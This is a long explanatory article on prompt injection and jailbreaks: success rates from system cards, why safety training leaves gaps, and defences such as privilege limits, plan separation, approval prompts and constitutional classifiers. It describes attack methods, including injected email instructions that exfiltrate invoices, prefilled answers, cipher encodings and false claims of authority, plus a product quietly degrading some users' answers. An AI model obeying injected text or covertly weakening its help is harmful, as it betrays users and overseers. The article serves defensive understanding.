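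The trend is real, but the number of stages is a poor measure of danger. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by security researchers, who have reason to show off elaborate attacks. They count an email that merely stays in a searchable mailbox as persistence, which adds a stage to many simple attacks. But a flaw that could leak secrets from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has only three stages. At least three of the 36 cases are not prompt injections in the narrower sense, because the attacker typed directly to the AI system. The study is better evidence of how much attackers can make an injected agent do than of how often they do it.

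### How often injections succeed

AI companies publish prompt injection rates in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany new models. In September 2026, Anthropic published rates for Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave them for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for Astra's successor on 17 November.

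Both September cards include a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The test uses attacks from public contests that had worked on several models, and it covers coding, software tool use, and computer use, in which the model operates a screen as a person would. Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 1.0%. The 15-attempt figure for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

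The two companies' results are only roughly comparable. The sets of attacks differed slightly, with 1,804 in Anthropic's test and 1,810 in OpenAI's. Gray Swan also tested Fable 5.1 with its general misuse classifiers on but without Anthropic's protections against prompt injection, which might have lowered its rate further. According to Anthropic, most other developers' leading models had rates between 24% and 53% over 15 attempts.

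Testing against a set of known attacks can also make a model look safer than it is. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% over 15 attempts when it came out. The same model's rate was 4.8% on the larger and newer set of attacks in the Fable 5.1 card.

Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained Shade on the test scenarios and allowed it 200 attempts at each. In a separate browser test, Anthropic reused attacks developed against an older model, with ten attempts per scenario. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1 with and without the specific protections against injection.

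| Type of work | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, protections off | Successful attempts, protections on | Scenarios with at least one success, protections on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

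Success in the coding tests depended heavily on the attacker. Against the same model, Fable 5.1, a better-trained attacker raised the share of successful attempts with protections on from about 2% to 13%. An attacker with 200 tries eventually succeeded in nine out of ten scenarios. In February, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. By September, the stronger version of Shade could succeed in at least 35 of 40 coding scenarios on every Claude model Anthropic listed, even with protections on. Opus 4.6 was not listed, but its perfect score was probably partly due to a weaker attacker.

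Models have become better at resisting prompt injection when they use a computer. VentureBeat reported that with safeguards on, attackers given 200 attempts got past Opus 4.6 in 57.1% of cases. That matches 8 out of 14, so the test probably had 14 scenarios, like the one in September, when Fable 5.1 failed in two. The tests may have differed in other ways, but the drop is large.

One of Anthropic's other safeguards caused many of Fable 5.1's failures. When its classifiers flag a request as possible misuse for hacking, the product can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade, this happened to about 64% of requests. Every successful attack was against Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison isn't quite even, because the classifiers may have sent Opus 4.8 the more dangerous attacks. Still, a measure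 meant to stop users from misusing the model left some of them more exposed to other people's attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Attacks succeeded less often in OpenAI's own tests than in Gray Swan's. About 0.2% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra and 3.8% against GPT-5.6 Sol. But the tests use GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist injection, so Astra had already been trained against similar attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages don't measure the probability of a breach in real use.

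They could be too high or too low for that purpose. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack and risk detection with every attempt. But they can also try many victims at once. If an email worked on 0.1% of assistants, sending it to 100,000 users would compromise about 100 of their assistants, with only one attempt per user.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

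Developers can counter prompt injection by training the model more thoroughly in the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI does this partly through adversarial training, in which GPT-Red generates attacks and the main model learns to resist them while still completing the user's task.

Developers can also mark where outside text begins and ends. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's version, called spotlighting, which helps isolate untrusted input. David C agrees that marking makes injection harder. He is warier of filters that block known attack phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

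These methods are attractive because the agent can keep all its tools. But they make the agent less useful, because people often want it to follow instructions in a document. Maria might ask her assistant to fill in a supplier's form according to the directions at the top, or to do what a client asks in an email. A model that ignored every outside instruction couldn't do either job. The model has to judge which instructions fall within Maria's request, and an attacker can try to make his own instructions look as though they do.

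The fall in OpenAI's rates suggests that better training can make such mistakes rare, but whether the remaining ones are acceptable depends on what the agent can do when it fails.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

The other response is to build the product so that a successful injection does little harm. David C recommends protections that follow fixed rules rather than depend on the model's judgement. He cites a principle from an online discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. Under this principle, while Maria's assistant was reading a stranger's email, it would be able to summarise the message but not search her other mail or send anything.

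That would have stopped the theft, but the assistant could no longer have looked up an old invoice to answer a supplier's question, which is the sort of chore Maria wanted to hand over. A looser rule might let it send data, but only to approved addresses. This would keep the assistant more useful, but someone has to maintain the list. Researchers who tested Salesforce's Agentforce found that an approved web address had expired and that anyone could buy it for $5, which gave them a way to get customer data out.

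A more elaborate design separates data from control. The model plans its actions from the user's request before it reads any outside text, and the software prevents that text from changing the plan. If Maria asks for a summary, the plan is to read her new messages and write one, so an instruction in a message to find invoices can't add a search. David C calls work by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google and the Swiss university ETH one of the first major publications on preventing injection through design.

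An agent with a fixed plan can't easily do jobs in which the next step depends on what it reads. Maria could ask the assistant for a summary, but she couldn't ask it to go through her messages and deal with whatever needs doing. The design also doesn't guarantee an accurate summary, because the planted text can still influence what the model writes. Brodt and colleagues report that researchers have got around one version of the design by planting instructions that take effect only later in the conversation, after the protected step is over.

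A third option is to have the agent ask the user before it does anything important. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with confusing instructions and complicated permissions, though the test covered agents' mistakes in general, not injection specifically. Instructions on when to seek approval cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, which already made fewer mistakes, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks did not improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it).

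This policy relies on the model to request approval when it is needed, and injected instructions might stop it from doing so. Approval is a stronger protection if the software itself pauses before every payment or outgoing message. But then Maria has to respond to requests all day, and she may start to approve them without reading them. Even a careful user can be fooled, because a request to send three invoices to an accounts department looks routine.

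Anthropic has partly automated this check. Its auto mode, now the default in its coding product Claude Code, inspects incoming material for injected instructions and uses another classifier to block dangerous actions. This protection produced the 0% rate for web browsing in the table. It interrupts users less than constant approval requests would, but its classifiers are also learned systems and can make mistakes.

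Developers can combine these methods and restrict each agent according to its job. An assistant that summarises public web pages needs few restrictions because it has nothing for an attacker to steal. One that handles payroll needs many more, and its owner may decide it shouldn't read outside email at all. David C also advises companies to record what their agents do and investigate failed actions, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the early ones may reveal the attack.

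### Why no one promises a complete fix

The companies that sell agents do not claim to have solved prompt injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Around the same time, Anthropic published results from tests of a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.5, in which an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. PYMNTS reported an attack success rate of 1% and described even this as a meaningful risk.

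David C goes further and warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If an organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after it has limited an agent's powers, he says, the job may not be a good use for a language model. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites. Safer methods became standard only after a decade of break-ins.

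## Why does safety training leave these gaps?

AI companies have trained their models against jailbreaks for years, and leading models now refuse almost every plainly stated harmful request. Researchers have four main explanations for why less direct requests still get through. Training a model to refuse competes with training it to be helpful. Refusal training also covers fewer situations than the model's abilities do. Refusal may depend too heavily on the first few words of an answer. Finally, some requests are harmful only when the wrong person makes them, and a model can't tell from the text who is asking.

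These explanations lead to different expectations about future models. If models fail mainly because they don't understand what a user is trying to do, more capable ones should resist attacks better. If the cause is the training method or information the model never receives, greater capability may not help much.

### Competing aims

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, traced jailbreaks to two features of training. They called the first "competing objectives". A chatbot learns to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually don't conflict, but an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing a very improbable sentence. The model then has to go against some part of its training, and sometimes it complies with the harmful request.

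The conflict between safety and other goals is built into the training method. OpenAI's training formula for InstructGPT rewards answers that graders prefer. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from its earlier version and rewards it for still predicting ordinary text well. These extra terms help keep the model fluent and capable, but they mean that training weighs safety against other goals instead of treating it as an absolute requirement.

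Wei and colleagues tested the idea on 32 harmful requests, which they took or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. One attack surrounded the request with instructions that made a refusal awkward to write, and it worked on 25% of the requests to GPT-4. When the researchers reversed the instructions and changed nothing else, the attack worked on none. The conflict between the instructions and a refusal therefore mattered, not just the extra text.

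### Abilities that refusal does not cover

The Berkeley researchers called the other feature "mismatched generalisation". Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, which leaves gaps that attackers exploit with verse and ciphers.

A comparison of two OpenAI models supports this. When the researchers encoded the 32 requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to decode them and gave harmful answers to only 3%. GPT-4, the more capable model, could decode them and gave harmful answers to 34%. The small models that resisted harmful requests written as poems better than larger models in the same family may be a more recent example of the same effect.

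Training against known attacks closed only some of the gaps. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the study failed against it. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks worked. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not be enough to close the gaps, because safety training must also cover each new ability a model gains.

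The study was done without access to details of how the companies had trained these models, which are now long out of date, and it counted any answer on the forbidden subject as a success, whether or not it was correct. "Mismatched generalisation" is easy to apply after the fact, since almost any successful attack in an odd form can be attributed to a gap in training. The idea is more useful when used to predict which requests a model will fail to refuse.

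If a model's refusals cover fewer cases than its abilities do, it should sometimes work out a harmful aim and still go along with it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested this prediction on a small reasoning model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, after each of two kinds of extra safety training. Both versions refused every time when a long input stated the harmful aim outright. When the model had to piece the aim together from fragments, 18% of one version's answers were unsafe and 45% of the other's. Much of the improvement from safety training on the easier task did not carry over to the harder one.

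### Refusals only a few words deep

Because each token in an answer depends on those before it, the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful remainder, given that opening)

Safety training can bring the probability of a harmful response close to zero just by making the model very unlikely to open with a harmful sentence. The model then looks safe, but if something gets it past the opening, the rest of the response may follow much as it would have without safety training.

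*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that models do take this shortcut. The researchers gave 330 harmful requests to small open-weight models from Meta and Google. Meta's Llama-2 chat model began its answer with one of two stock refusal phrases 96% of the time. The version of Llama-2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal, that share fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. Those few words had most of the effect of safety training, because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

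The same thing happens in reverse. When the safety-trained Llama-2 was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content 42% of the time. With the first 40 tokens, the rate was 57%. Qi and colleagues also compared the predictions of the models with and without safety training at each position in a harmful answer. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

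The shortcut follows from how developers train models. People who write example answers don't begin to explain a crime and then refuse halfway through, so the training data rarely contains that pattern. The reward stage doesn't add it either, because once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, and the reward model has almost no harmful continuations to penalize.

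Qi and colleagues tested this explanation by training Llama-2 further on 256 examples of the missing pattern, in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The table shows how often three kinds of attack succeeded after this training.

| Weakness tested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing an answer that has started badly | 42–57% | 3–5% |
| Strings found by automated search (two sets of requests) | 37% and 66% | 18% and 19% |
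| Chance variation between answers (two sets of requests) | 55% and 84% | 11% and 1% |

The model lost little of its general usefulness. In a standard comparison of answers to ordinary requests, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Correcting shallow refusal made several quite different attacks less effective, which is good evidence that it causes some failures. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result from changing the order of models' training examples. Across three models, the staged order suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as a standard method, and most of the advantage remained well into the answer.

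But the searched strings still worked almost a fifth of the time after the correction, so shallow refusal can't be the whole explanation. It also doesn't account well for attacks that rely on a false story. If a model treats a user as a licensed security tester, even deep training to refuse harmful requests gives it no reason to start refusing halfway through the answer.

### The same words from a defender and a thief

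Suppose two people ask a chatbot, in the same words, how thieves get into cars that have wireless keys. One manages a car park and wants to protect her customers, and the other wants to steal a car.

An honest person and a thief can send a model the same message, and the model should help only the honest person. Suppose a share *t* of the people who send this message are thieves, and the model answers with probability *a*. Then the model helps a thief in *t* × *a* of cases and turns away an honest person in (1 − *t*) × (1 − *a*) of them. Raising *a* turns away fewer honest people but helps more thieves. A more intelligent model faces the same trade-off, because nothing in the text distinguishes a thief from an honest person.

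A legitimate user can explain who they are, but an attacker can copy the explanation. This is why the claim to be testing a network's defences, which worked on Claude in LayerX's experiment, is hard to deal with through training alone.

OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) supports this explanation. When OpenAI let its o1-preview and o1-mini models think for longer before answering, many kinds of attack became less successful, and their success rates often fell to near zero. The clearest exception was an automated attacker that tried to get answers to a standard set of harmful requests. Some of those requests were for information that OpenAI's rules allow in certain circumstances, and the attacker kept finding circumstances in which the model was supposed to answer. More thinking made no difference there because the model was already following its rules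 correctly.

The same reasoning may help explain why some subjects are better protected than others. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, suggests that misuse is easier to block without obstructing legitimate users when few harmless requests resemble it. Few people have a good reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so *t* is high and refusals block few legitimate users. Many more have a good reason to ask how a computer network could be attacked.

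A model can sometimes give only the safe part of an answer instead of answering fully or refusing. The car park manager mainly needs to know which cars are at risk and how their owners can protect them, which would be of limited use to a thief. OpenAI's rules for its reasoning models include this approach, called a "safe completion", for subjects such as self-harm and medical advice. Safe completions work less well for professionals who need the dangerous details themselves, such as a security tester who has to show that a weakness is real.

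### Do more capable models resist better?

When Xander Davies of the AI Security Institute started working on jailbreaks, some people expected the problem to shrink as models became clever enough to see what a user was doing. In a conference talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said his team had not yet seen this ability become the main source of improvement.

The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how well the models withstood attacks from a public contest that it ran with Gray Swan. The relationship between the two had an R² of 0.097. R² measures how much of the variation in one quantity a straight-line relationship with another accounts for:

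R² = 1 − (variation left over after using the line ÷ total variation)

This value can range from 0, where a model's science score doesn't help predict its resistance, to 1, where it predicts resistance exactly. A value of 0.097 means that science scores account for about 10% of the variation in resistance, and other factors account for the rest. Predicting each model's resistance from the line would typically be only about 5% more accurate than guessing the average every time.

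Capability may still help, since Davies described a slight tendency for more capable models to do better. The comparison mixes models from companies with very different safety work, so it doesn't show what would happen if one company improved its model's abilities and changed nothing else. It also relies on a single test of capability and predates the models of 2026.

The Institute attributes most of the variation to the effort that companies put into building and testing their defences. The best evidence comes from comparisons within a single model, where general capability is the same. Davies's team needed about 30 times as long to break one model's protections against biological misuse as to get other harmful content from it, and the company had concentrated on biology. But a strict safeguard would also block fewer legitimate requests in biology, so effort may not explain the whole difference.

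Comparisons between companies support the same conclusion. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that when the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026, the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking them varied more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best. All four models came from leading companies, so differences in general ability are unlikely to explain so large a spread.

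"Effort" covers more than safety training, though. The Institute credits the gains partly to newer training methods, but also to classifiers around the model and to companies fixing universal jailbreaks faster. It warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the system monitoring it falls behind, for example when the model understands a language that the monitor doesn't. Wei and colleagues predicted this in 2023, arguing that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

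### Training a model to reason about its rules

Greater ability might help more if developers trained models to use it for safety. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI did this with o1 and related models. The method teaches a model the text of the safety rules and trains it to think about them before it answers, whereas ordinary safety training leaves the model to infer the rules from many examples of good and bad answers.

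OpenAI starts by giving a reasoning model a request along with the rules on that subject, and asks it to cite them as it works out its answer. A second model, the judge, also has the rules and scores the result several times. OpenAI keeps the lowest score, in case one reading missed a mistake, and discards the weaker examples. It then removes the rules from the requests and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that the model has to recall the rules. Finally, OpenAI rewards the model for answers that comply with the rules. It hides the model's reasoning from the judge at this stage, because rewarding good-looking reasoning might teach the model to write deceptive reasoning.

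OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting the most effective 10% of jailbreaks for each request | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Answering harmless questions that contain alarming words | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Translating or editing harmful text where the rules allow it | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Answering other requests that the rules allow | 0.69 | 0.84 |

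o1 resisted jailbreaks better while also refusing fewer harmless requests, so the improvement did not come from simply refusing more. In one example, its ability to decode a disguised request helped it identify the trick and refuse. Giving o1 more time to think also improved its resistance to jailbreaks, which is consistent with OpenAI's later experiments.

These results are strong, but they come from the company's own tests, which used attacks that researchers already knew. An attacker who studies o1 could look for new ones. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the two models differed in more than their safety training. Guan and colleagues isolated that effect in a smaller experiment, and found that the model resisted attacks better when both stages of training included safety examples than when only one did. But in that experiment, the safety training also made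 the model refuse more harmless requests.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Princeton researchers Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) have since questioned how much the thinking itself contributes to safety. They studied four moderate-sized open-weight reasoning models from Alibaba, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI. They trained a simple statistical tool to predict, from a model's internal state at the very start of its reasoning, whether it would eventually refuse. Given one case that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the tool correctly identified which was which 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The first word of the reasoning barely helped predict the outcome, so the information was in the model's internal state and not in anything it had written.

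An early decision can be the right one, since many requests are plainly harmful or plainly fine, so the Princeton researchers also tested whether thinking changed the outcome. Once a model had completed a fifth of its reasoning, fresh attempts from that point nearly always ended the same way. The reasoning sometimes seemed to switch between reasons for and against answering, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no measurable effect on the final answer. For each model, at least 70% of requests had the same outcome with thinking on or off, and thinking didn't make any model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

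Extra safety training didn't reliably solve this. One method cut the share of harmful requests that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B complied with from 87% to 31%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 45%. Another had the opposite effect on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, cutting refusals of harmless requests from 45% to 15% but raising compliance with harmful ones from 27% to 72%. Ri and colleagues chose difficult harmful requests, so the rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use. But the changes show that most of these methods altered how willing a model was to answer overall, without making it much better at telling which requests were harmful.

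*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that several reasoning models with incomplete safety training kept a strong internal signal of refusal while they reasoned, but that this signal dropped sharply just before the answer began. This is in some tension with the Princeton finding that the outcome is largely settled at the start. The two studies used different models and measured different things, but both suggest that sensible-looking reasoning about safety doesn't guarantee a safe answer.

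Small models may also learn to reason about rules while keeping some of their earlier unsafe behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on safety reasoning written by stronger ones. The small models learned the style of reasoning but sometimes still gave unsafe answers, and those answers were closer to what the model would have produced before the training. For many of the requests that had drawn an unsafe answer, the model answered safely in more than half of eight further attempts. When the researchers had each model produce eight answers and chose the one least like its output before the training, attack success rates fell by 28% to 35% on average across three tests. The models' scores on maths and general knowledge also fell somewhat.

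The evidence against reasoning as a defence comes mostly from small and medium-sized models, and the evidence for it mostly from larger commercial ones. Both could be right, since OpenAI trained its models intensively to use their reasoning for safety, and a larger model may be better at spotting a trick. In Cisco's tests, another commercial model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, failed far less often in conversation with its reasoning switched on. Reasoning can help a model recognise disguised requests, but the ability to reason does not ensure that it will, and even perfect reasoning about the rules could not distinguish the car park manager from the thief.

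### When the weights are public

A company that runs its own model can make up for weak safety training with classifiers, monitoring and account controls. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without these, so safety training is often the only safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people can undo this training cheaply with basic techniques.

Businesses can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they adapt it to their own work. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 to summarise conversations, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they limited how far the new training could change the first few tokens of an answer, the share rose only to 3.2%. The damage varies between models, and Google's Gemma hardly changed in either case. Developers could apply this limit to protect customers who adapt a model through the developer's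 own service, but it wouldn't stop someone who has downloaded the model and wants to remove its refusals.

The Institute found that experts could jailbreak open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed ones. But the open-weight models took about as long to jailbreak as closed models with weaker defences, and about as long as well-defended models did on less protected subjects. Keeping a model closed makes stronger protection possible, but the company still has to provide it.

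FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, shows that a good refusal record can be misleading. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) asked the model for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every direct request, but three attacks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every subject area. Two of the attacks gave the model false context about its situation or the user's authority, and the third exploited its tendency to continue an answer that has already begun.

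The researchers ran all three attacks through DeepSeek's official service without altering the model, so the result shows how weak the safety training was before anyone tried to remove it. Any other protection on the service also failed to stop the attacks. The model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. One of the attacks was a public jailbreak for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new one, so DeepSeek either had not trained the new model against this known attack or had done so without success.

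The company could still block that jailbreak on its own service with a classifier or more training, but it can't repair copies people have already downloaded, which remain open to the same attack. Struppek and colleagues point out that many people with little skill can then use the same fixed piece of text.

Open-weight models also limit what the safeguards on closed models can achieve. In late 2025, the Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, strong safeguards can keep that ability from most attackers until an open model gains it too. The Institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer", in which governments and companies can prepare for wider access. Filtering dangerous material out of open models' training data might extend the buffer, though the Institute considers it unclear how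 well this works in practice.

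## What do filters and monitoring add, and what do they cost?

Classifiers and monitoring can stop some of the misuse that safety training misses. But they use computing power and prevent some honest users from getting help, and monitoring requires the company to store what its customers write.

Much of the public evidence about classifiers comes from Anthropic, which has published unusually detailed measurements of its own classifiers. The measurements are informative, but Anthropic chose the tests and sells the product.

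### How a classifier learns what to block

A crude filter could block every message that contains a word from a list. It would block a student's question about what nerve gas is, but miss a dangerous request that avoided the listed words. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models that learn from examples instead. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company trains them.

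The developers start by writing a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, blocked topics include acquiring restricted chemicals, and allowed topics include explaining high-school chemistry. Listing allowed topics is essential because a classifier that learned only from dangerous examples might block anything to do with chemistry.

A language model with no refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with answers. Other software translates and rewords these examples and puts some into known jailbreak formats, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. The developers also use a model to generate new attacks. To reduce false positives, they add a large collection of harmless text from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

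Finally, the developers train an input classifier and an output classifier on the labelled examples. After every token, the output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. This lets users read an answer as the model writes it, without waiting for a check at the end.

To cover a new danger, the company can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model. But the software around the classifiers also has to work. During an early trial, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had in fact flagged the harmful answers correctly, but a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through.

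### What the first version achieved

Sharma and colleagues tested a version of the classifiers focused on chemical weapons, using jailbreak attempts that they had kept out of its training. The model refused 14% of the attempts on its own and more than 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers also made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, about one request in 260, and increased the computing power needed to run it by 23.7%.

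People spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, and none got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But that prototype refused far more harmless requests than the later version, so the best security result and the modest drawbacks come from different systems. In a later public challenge run by Anthropic, four participants got past the classifiers on every question.

### Checking the question and answer together

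The original output classifier checked an answer without the question, so it could miss answers that look harmless on their own and are dangerous only as a reply to a particular question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic fixed much of this problem with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer in the context of the whole conversation. It used about 50% more computing power than the older pair of classifiers.

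The researchers then reduced the computation needed by using two stages. A lightweight classifier checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it never blocks anyone itself. In the final design, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal state. The model computes that state anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. (The Princeton researchers used a similar tool to predict refusals.) The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

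The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
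| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newest design in the table needs far less extra computing power than the oldest. If the oldest added roughly the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues found, the newest would add less than 1%. The newest refused one in 2,000 requests in ordinary use, and some of the refused requests may have been real attempts at misuse.

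The improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few serious vulnerabilities. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 queries, so finding only one could be partly luck. They found eight in 993,000 queries across the three newer designs, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. That is better evidence that checking the whole exchange helps, although the test questions, rewards and protected models also changed between trials.

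Two similar classifiers can miss the same attacks, so the probe may also help by catching some that an ordinary classifier misses. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with an ordinary classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with an ordinary classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two ordinary classifiers.

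### Where to set the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and its developers have to decide how high the score must be before the software blocks a request. Imagine a company that receives 100,000 harmless requests about computer security every day, along with 100 harmful ones. Its classifier scores each request from 0 to 100. The company could choose among three thresholds, with these invented results:

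| Block at or above | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 50 | 90 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 99 | 1 | 10,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 stops 20 more harmful requests but blocks 900 more harmless ones, or 45 for each additional harmful request stopped. Lowering it from 50 to 20 stops only nine more harmful requests and blocks another 9,000 harmless ones, or 1,000 for each harmful request stopped. At a threshold of 20, about 99% of blocked requests are harmless.

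Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed request does harm *M* and a false positive does harm *F*, moving from 50 to 20 makes sense only when 9 × *M* is greater than 9,000 × *F*, so *M* must be more than 1,000 times *F*. A company might reasonably reject that change for clumsy spam and accept it for help with a biological weapon.

The lower threshold also makes jailbreaking harder, because the attacker has to disguise the request more thoroughly. Suppose a harmful request would normally score 85, and an attacker finds wording that brings it down to 40. That wording gets past a threshold of 50 but not one of 20.

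### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the "safety margin", and it made the margin much larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier release.

In a later post, Anthropic divided requests about computer security into four categories. Many of these requests are "dual use", meaning they could help either a defender or an attacker.

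| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a network to test it, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
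| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, studying logs | Allow, apart from mistakes and some requests caught in the margin |

High-risk dual use poses the same problem as the question about stealing cars. For now, Anthropic refuses both the security tester and the criminal, so honest testers can't get help with legitimate work. The boundaries also depend on what other companies' models can do. Finding a software flaw counts as low-risk if other widely available models can easily find it, and as high-risk otherwise. As those models improve, some of what Fable 5 refuses today should become acceptable.

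With a margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier's boundary may yield only low-risk help that the company would have preferred to allow. But each time the margin is widened, the classifier flags more harmless requests. The one that Anthropic added after a US government order in June 2026 blocks one reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

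At launch, Fable 5 redirected certain requests about biology, chemistry and hacking to Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Users still got a reply, which made false positives less annoying.

Users also want to know when they are getting a weaker answer. Anthropic at first quietly reduced the quality of Fable 5's answers to people training advanced language models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the reaction was so hostile that the company soon began openly passing those requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Hidden safeguards give attackers less to learn from, but honest customers can't trust a product that uses them.

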